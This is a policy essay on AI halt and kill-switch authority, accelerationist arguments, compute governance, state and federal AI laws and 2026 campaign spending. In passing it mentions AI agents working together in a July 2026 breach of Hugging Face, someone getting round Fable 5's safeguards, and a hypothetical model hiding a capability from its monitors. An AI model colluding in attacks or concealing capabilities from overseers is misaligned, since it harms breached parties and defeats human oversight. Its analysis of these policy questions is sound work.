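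Amodei called for a slowdown in September, but Washington did not take up his request. Parekh describes both the US and Chinese governments as "handing the brake back to the companies". Sacks answered that the companies don't need Washington's permission to slow down, according to the headline of *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026).

Sacks is right about a company acting alone. OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks that summer without needing official approval. But a company that stops for six months while its competitors carry on may return with an outdated product and fewer customers. An agreement among the competitors would solve that problem, but antitrust law may forbid it, so the companies might well need permission for a joint slowdown. They would also need the government to bind a developer that refused to join.

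Sacks and Andreessen have money at stake too. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) points out that early investors in AI like Andreessen are among those who stand to gain most from it. Rules that leave start-ups and open models alone also favour a16z's portfolio. That doesn't refute Andreessen's argument, any more than Anthropic's revenue refutes Amodei's. Andreessen concedes the principle, writing that it isn't enough to "impugn their motives" and that the Baptists may be right. His theory is therefore most useful as a warning about how to write a halt law, and can't be used to decide whether such a law is needed.

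### Whether a halt would need a police state

Andreessen also argues that governments could stop AI only by becoming tyrannical. He writes that AI, unlike plutonium, is maths and code that anyone can learn from free courses and open-source software. Stopping its spread, he argues, would take "totalitarian oppression" so severe that no society would be left to protect. He imagines a world government monitoring every computer and "jackbooted thugs in black helicopters" seizing graphics processors, the chips on which developers train most AI.

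He also expects any such power to grow. He says he watched this happen in social media, where systems for removing plainly terrible content led officials and activists to demand the removal of much more. He thinks AI matters more than social media because it will probably become the "control layer for everything in the world". Alan Jacobs replies in his notes on the essay that the abuse of a thing is no argument against its proper use, or there could be no laws at all. Jacobs is right, but his reply doesn't address how likely the abuse is. An official who can withdraw a model can also set conditions for its return, and these could cover its political answers as easily as its security.

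Verdon has argued in interviews, including one with the podcaster Lex Fridman in December 2023, that concentrating AI in a few hands is a serious danger in itself, and that fear of AI helps governments and large companies concentrate it. People without capable AI of their own would depend on whoever had it, for information as well as work. Verdon would rather have many competing systems, so that no single owner's mistake or malice affects everyone. This idea follows from the claim in the early e/acc notes that adaptation needs variety.

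Competing AI systems restrain one another only if defence can keep up with attack. Someone who uses AI to make a pathogen could do enormous damage before anyone else's AI had helped to produce a vaccine. AI agents may also cooperate rather than compete. The agents behind July's breach of Hugging Face worked together, though they all ran on one company's models and so weren't the competitors Verdon has in mind. A power to stop AI is also narrower than central control, since being able to stop a model doesn't give a government the power to run it.

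Safety advocates reply that a government that wanted to stop the next frontier model would have to inspect a limited number of large buildings and could ignore laptops. Frontier models are trained in huge data centres full of specialised chips. Nvidia designs most of those chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, argues that governments can detect, measure and withhold computing power far more easily than data or algorithms. It recommends excluding small-scale computing from such rules, partly to protect privacy.

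The June restrictions confirmed that stopping a hosted model is easy. One letter to Anthropic was enough to make Fable 5 unavailable worldwide, without any searches of homes or seizures of chips. That ease is also a reason to worry about abuse. Masnick (2026), in *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models*, complains that Anthropic got no due process and notes that it was already in a dispute with the administration over limits on military use of its models. Anthropic said that other publicly available models could find the same software flaws without anyone bypassing a safeguard. None of this proves that the government was punishing a critic, but it does show why a company in Anthropic's position might suspect it, and a court would have had few published standards for checking that suspicion.

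The way the restrictions ended supports Verdon's fear more than Andreessen's. Selected partners got Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 before everyone else, so officials had begun to influence who could use the best AI.

### Buterin's proposal

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, shares much of Verdon's suspicion of concentrated power but takes the risk from AI seriously. In his January 2025 essay *d/acc: one year later*, he proposed a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years, to buy time to prepare if superintelligence seemed dangerously close. He would try legal liability first and restrict computing power only if liability proved too weak.

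In the most developed version, manufacturers would build a small trusted chip into industrial AI hardware but not into consumer devices, so nobody would need to search homes. The hardware would keep running only if it received three signatures every week, one from each of three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work for every device, so nobody could keep one favoured data centre running while shutting down its competitors. This would prevent a repeat of the selective access that followed the June restrictions.

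Because the scheme requires all three signatures, any one of the three bodies could shut down the world's AI data centres by failing to sign, whether through error, a cyberattack or blackmail. Chips made before the scheme began would have no switch. A shutdown on this scale would also stop most use of existing models, including in hospitals, so Andreessen's argument about lives lost to delay applies more strongly to it than to a ban on new training runs.

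Accelerationists can also reply that computing power will not remain a bottleneck. If the amount needed to reach a given level of ability fell by a factor of six each year, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost less than $500,000 in three years, which thousands of organisations could afford. The same trend would cancel out a 90 per cent cut in computing power after about 15 months and a 99 per cent cut after about two and a half years. Progress would continue during the cut, though probably more slowly, because researchers need computers to test their ideas.

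Horowitz made a related point in a July 2024 podcast, which Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* transcribes in part. He mocked Biden's White House for believing that only a few companies could field big models, and said its officials had apparently never heard of distillation. If small developers can catch up by training on large models' answers or by building on open weights, controlling the few largest developers restrains the rest only temporarily.

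Andreessen's claim is therefore close to right about a permanent ban on some fixed level of AI ability. As training became cheaper, a government would have to monitor more and smaller computers, and eventually private ones. The claim is wrong about a halt of a year or so at the frontier, because few sites train frontier models and the next model's weights haven't yet left them. Buterin proposes this kind of temporary halt.

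### Accelerationists and the events of 2026

The Biden administration's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, but it did not give any official the power to block a release. Andreessen nonetheless said that Biden's approach to AI "would impose tyranny far beyond anything even imagined" by 20th-century Communists and Fascists, as quoted in Techdirt's *Trump’s AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate*. He and Horowitz cited AI policy as one reason they backed Trump in 2024. Less than two years later, Trump's administration forced released models offline.

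On 15 June 2026, three days after the Commerce letter, Mike Masnick, who edits the technology blog Techdirt, accused Trump's supporters in Silicon Valley of inconsistency. He wrote that some were defending the kind of act they had said would destroy American innovation, while others were "conspicuously quiet". Two weeks later he put Andreessen and Horowitz in the quiet group and said he could find no public sign that they regretted their choice.

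Andreessen posted at length about AI regulation on X that June. Coinlive, relaying a report by the Chinese crypto outlet Odaily, describes the post as satire in two halves. In one half, regulators crush garage start-ups, and he jokes about a ban on horse-drawn carriages. The other praises regulation for the order it would bring and the vast compliance industry it would create. According to Odaily, he drew no single conclusion, so neither half can safely be quoted as his own view. Coinlive reports the export controls as a separate matter, and a16z's summary of his conversation with Girishankar, published on 29 June, does not mention the restrictions either. Andreessen, a16z and Verdon do not appear to have taken a public position on the restrictions or on the AI Kill Switch Act.

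Masnick thinks the investors wanted access to power all along. His evidence is an interview in which another investor, Jason Calacanis, said that Silicon Valley turned against Biden because he "didn't return their calls". But Calacanis was explaining other people's views and doesn't speak for a16z. Masnick is also inferring a hidden motive from who benefits, much as Andreessen does with the people he calls bootleggers.

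In the 2024 podcast, Horowitz objected to acting on predictions but said that when things start happening that do need regulation, "then we should regulate them". He could answer that a report of someone getting round Fable 5's safeguards was an event, not a prediction. But the Commerce Department's June letter, which was private and took effect at once, is hard to reconcile with what the firm has published since. McCune wants regulators to give guidance before they enforce anything, to regulate the use of AI and not its development, and to carry the burden of proving that a rule is necessary.

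Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, did object publicly. In a passage that Techdirt reproduces, he argued that the administration had created a de facto licensing system, and that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to pass. He expected the administration to refuse every request for a general release until it wrote a standard. The Kill Switch Act would at least list in advance the incidents that justify an order. Lisa Klaassen and Frazier still find that the kill switch proposals they discuss leave it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what would be shut down and when that would be justified.

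## Federal preemption of state AI laws and the campaign money behind it

a16z has condensed its objections into a rule that lawmakers can apply to any bill: punish harmful uses of AI, but leave its development alone. California and New York have passed laws on the development of frontier AI, and Congress has not. Since 2025 the firm has therefore pressed for federal preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law.

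### Harmful use and development

Matt Perault, a16z's head of AI policy, defends the rule in *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast. a16z had recently bought the podcast's network, though the host, Nathan Labenz, disagreed with Perault on much of this. Perault compares AI with ordinary software. Nobody needs permission to write a program, but anyone who uses one to break the law can be prosecuted. He wants enforcement agencies to have more money and technical staff, and he wants new laws for harms that existing laws don't cover. He says the firm also has a financial reason to want this, because its funds last ten years and a boom that ended in public harm would ruin its returns.

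Perault's rule excludes most halt authority, because a licence to train and an order to stop training both regulate development. Withdrawing a released model is a harder case, since a court can already order a company to stop breaking the law, and the rule allows that. But halt authority lets an official act on what a model might do next, and a withdrawal also cuts off customers who have done nothing wrong. The AI Kill Switch Act is closer to the rule than a licence would be, because it requires an incident to have happened first. However, a model that hid a capability from its monitors could trigger an order without having harmed anyone.

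Labenz objected that punishment comes too late for some harms. If a laboratory accidentally leaked an engineered virus, fining it afterwards would not help the people the virus killed. Perault answered that even after COVID the country had not made such research unlawful, presumably because the same work helps to fight viruses. His example counts against him, because the federal government does restrict research when an accident could spread before anyone could be prosecuted. US laboratories must register with the government before they may hold certain dangerous pathogens. From 2014 to 2017 the government also paused funding for some experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and Trump ordered another pause in May 2025.

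The rule also fits the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face poorly. OpenAI was the only user of the agents involved. Computer crime law generally requires intent, and it would be hard to prove that a company intended an attack it didn't know about. Regulating how developers contain their tests would address the failure directly, but that would mean regulating development.

### The Little Tech Agenda and SB 1047

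a16z had entered politics openly by then. Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), in *The Little Tech Agenda*, call bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups. They promise to support politicians who help start-ups and oppose those who don't, whatever their party and their views on anything else.

They published the essay in July 2024, while California's legislature was considering SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. Before training a very large model, a developer would have had to build in the ability to fully shut down the training and every copy of the model under its control. The developer would also have had to write a safety protocol, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. No official could have shut down a model alone, but California's attorney general could have sued a developer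 that broke the law for penalties or a court order to stop.

a16z's part in this fight is well documented. Its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, wrote to Wiener that the bill's thresholds would burden start-ups, because training costs were rising and more young companies would cross the $100 million line. Several much larger companies objected as well, so the firm can't claim sole credit for the outcome.

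Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that a model's size and cost were a poor guide to its danger, since a small model in a risky setting could do more harm than a large one doing something trivial. This is partly a16z's argument, which also puts a model's use ahead of its scale. But Newsom also wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, which is close to Labenz's objection.

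### From the moratorium to a bill in Congress

In May 2025, House Republicans added a moratorium to Trump's budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. The House passed the bill by a single vote.

The ban was harder to pass in the Senate. A budget bill can pass there with a simple majority only if its provisions concern the budget, so Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money. Forty state attorneys general had already objected, and 17 Republican governors joined them. Cruz then negotiated a five-year version with Senator Marsha Blackburn, who withdrew her support within days. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters voted for removal once they had lost.

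a16z favoured preemption, but it doesn't appear to have written the moratorium, which came from Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The Financial Times reported that June that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were pressing the Senate to adopt it.

Republican leaders tried again in November 2025, when they considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill, and Trump publicly urged them to do it. That month, an advocacy group tied to Leading the Future, the political network that Andreessen and Horowitz help fund, announced a $10 million campaign for a national standard. The leaders gave up in early December because they lacked the votes.

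Trump then acted alone, issuing an executive order on 11 December that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list burdensome ones. The order also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with such laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so California's law stayed in force. David Sacks was the order's main advocate. Sriram Krishnan, a former a16z partner, also advised the White House on AI at the time. This gave the firm a sympathetic contact there, but it does not show that the firm shaped the order's text.

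The firm published its own plan, *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, on 17 December. It proposed that Congress govern the development of AI and that states keep the power to police harmful uses within their borders. Developers would publish basic facts about each model, such as who built it and what period its training data covers. Perault had suggested a similar fact sheet to Labenz. He argued that forcing companies to speculate about future dangers would probably violate the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. Knowing the training period helps customers judge a model's answers but would not help officials decide whether to halt the model.

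By June 2026, federal preemption had Democratic support. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). a16z wants the same division between federal and state authority, but that does not show that the firm influenced the draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group complained that the draft did too little about advanced AI.

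On 23 July, the day Lieu and Moran introduced their shutdown bill, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act with Trahan among its sponsors. It would require large developers to undergo independent audits, assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the uniform standards as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The bill would give the industry national standards, but it would also regulate development, which a16z's rule forbids. Congress has passed neither bill.

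### The case for one national rule

*What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) summarises the industry's argument that 50 different regimes would slow development and help China. A model trained in one state is sold in all of them, so a strict law in California can in practice bind a developer in Texas. Each new state law would also add to compliance costs, which weigh most on start-ups. In 2025, 38 states adopted about 100 AI measures, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures.

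But most of those measures concern topics such as deepfakes, chatbots and public agencies' use of AI, and few regulate the training of frontier models. The two best known, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, are now so similar that a company complying with one already meets most of the other's requirements, and their main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The patchwork argument is therefore weakest for laws on development, which a16z would override, and applies better to laws on use, many of which the firm would leave to the states. The firm could reply that a patchwork is easier to stop before the other 48 states pass their own laws.

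Perault objects to thresholds for a different reason. He thinks lawmakers who assume that only a few companies can build frontier AI will write rules that make that assumption true. When Labenz presented a bill that covers only five to fifteen companies as a compromise, Perault called this "the thing we fear most". As with the Kill Switch Act, a revenue threshold largely answers this objection, because a start-up can train a frontier model without crossing it.

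Critics of the 2025 moratorium also objected that Congress had no frontier AI law to replace the state laws, so overriding them would have left no specific rules for up to ten years. That was more than three times as long as ChatGPT had existed. Supporters could answer that a moratorium gives Congress time to write a national law, but it also removes the industry's main reason to want one, which is to replace several state laws with a reasonable federal one.

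OpenAI has tried to build a common standard through the states. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, reports that OpenAI's chief political strategist, Chris Lehane, calls this "reverse federalism", and that the company asked California to toughen a law it had once fought. At the same time, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was a major donor to Leading the Future, which wants to override state AI laws, so an executive's donation is a poor guide to what the company is asking for.

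### Whether a state can stop a model

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives a state official the power to stop a model.

Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 omits SB 1047's shutdown requirement and its ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model.

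New York came closer to letting courts keep a dangerous model off the market. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and let the attorney general seek an injunction. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December only after legislators had agreed to amendments that removed the ban and replaced most of the bill with rules modelled on SB 53. The amended law, due to take effect in January 2027, requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

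Preempting these laws would therefore leave existing halt authority in place, but it would remove some of the information that an order to stop might rest on. California may pass incident reports to the federal government, and a federal official who wanted to halt a model would need this kind of evidence. Perault doubts that such paperwork prevents many accidents. Labenz largely agreed, but thought its purpose was to keep the public informed. The FRONTIER Act's reports could replace that information, while the 2025 moratorium offered no replacement.

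Preemption would also stop states from passing another bill like SB 1047. Such a bill would regulate development, so the three-year draft would have blocked it. States could still enforce their general laws, which fit a16z's rule. In October 2026, for example, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection law over alleged harm to children. Courts in such cases can order a company to change or stop a practice, though usually long after the harm began.

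Preemption would hardly change federal power. The Commerce Department's June restrictions on Anthropic rested on federal export law, which no preemption bill would affect. If Congress overrode the states and did nothing else, the federal government would be the only one in the country that could readily take a frontier model offline, an odd result for investors who fear concentrated government power.

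### Leading the Future and its opponents

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Leading the Future runs several, with one arm for each party. It began in August 2025 with about $100 million in announced funding. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each, according to Fortune's review of the filings, cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Brockman and his wife, Anna, were also among the biggest donors.

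In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) traces the method to Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024 to punish hostile candidates and reward friendly ones in both parties. Andreessen and Horowitz had promised to use the same method in *The Little Tech Agenda*.

The main target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman and co-author of the RAISE Act, who ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him before the Democratic primary in June 2026. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, spent more to support him. Stan puts Public First's spending at about $15 million, but Sledge's analysis of federal records gives $21.3 million for both networks together, which would put Public First's share at about $13 million. By Sledge's figures, the race accounted for about two fifths of the networks' spending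 on primaries.

Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The result kept one author of a state law out of Congress but did not gain Leading the Future an ally. It is also unclear whether the group's advertising decided the race, since Bores had at least as much outside money behind him.

Even more strangely, the network spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, the Kill Switch Act's Republican sponsor, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. That was less than 1 per cent of the $28.4 million it had spent by mid-October, and much of its late money went to candidates who were going to win anyway. The network was probably trying to buy goodwill with a safe incumbent. Still, the spending suggests that sponsoring a federal shutdown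 power did not disqualify a candidate from its support, whereas writing a state law had drawn millions of dollars in spending against Bores.

By then donors were withdrawing their support. Brockman withdrew a $25 million donation after OpenAI's staff protested, and a representative of the investor Ron Conway said that Conway regretted giving at all. Leading the Future reported no new donations for the third quarter. Safety groups were still raising money. Guardrails Alliance announced $1.65 million in new donations and had spent $1.2 million against candidates Leading the Future supported. Another new group, Tomorrow Together, announced $4 million in spending. Public First gave a further $3 million to a super PAC backing Wiener, who was running for Congress in San Francisco.

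The safety side has corporate money too. Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First on the condition that none of the money went to elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts the industry's political giving before the midterms at more than $180 million, but that total includes donors from both camps, so it doesn't measure spending against regulation alone.

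In the general election, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican senator from South Carolina. Graham, whose Democratic opponent called her "Data Center Darline", lost, as did most Republicans whom either camp backed in close races. Leading the Future ended the election with just over $20 million left. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found the day after the vote that crypto and AI super PACs together had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by then.

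These defeats are weak evidence of what voters think about government power to halt AI development. Democrats did well nationally, and Graham ran about 10 points behind her own party's candidate for governor (Gioino 2026, *In Democrats’ second Senate flip of the night*). Much of the anger at the industry concerned data centres, which voters rejected in 40 of 41 ballot measures. The safer conclusion is that a large fund did not make opposition to AI regulation popular. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

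Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the differing state laws to remain in place but sees a chance of a federal standard. That standard could give a16z the single national rule it has asked for, but with duties on developers that the firm has spent two years trying to prevent.
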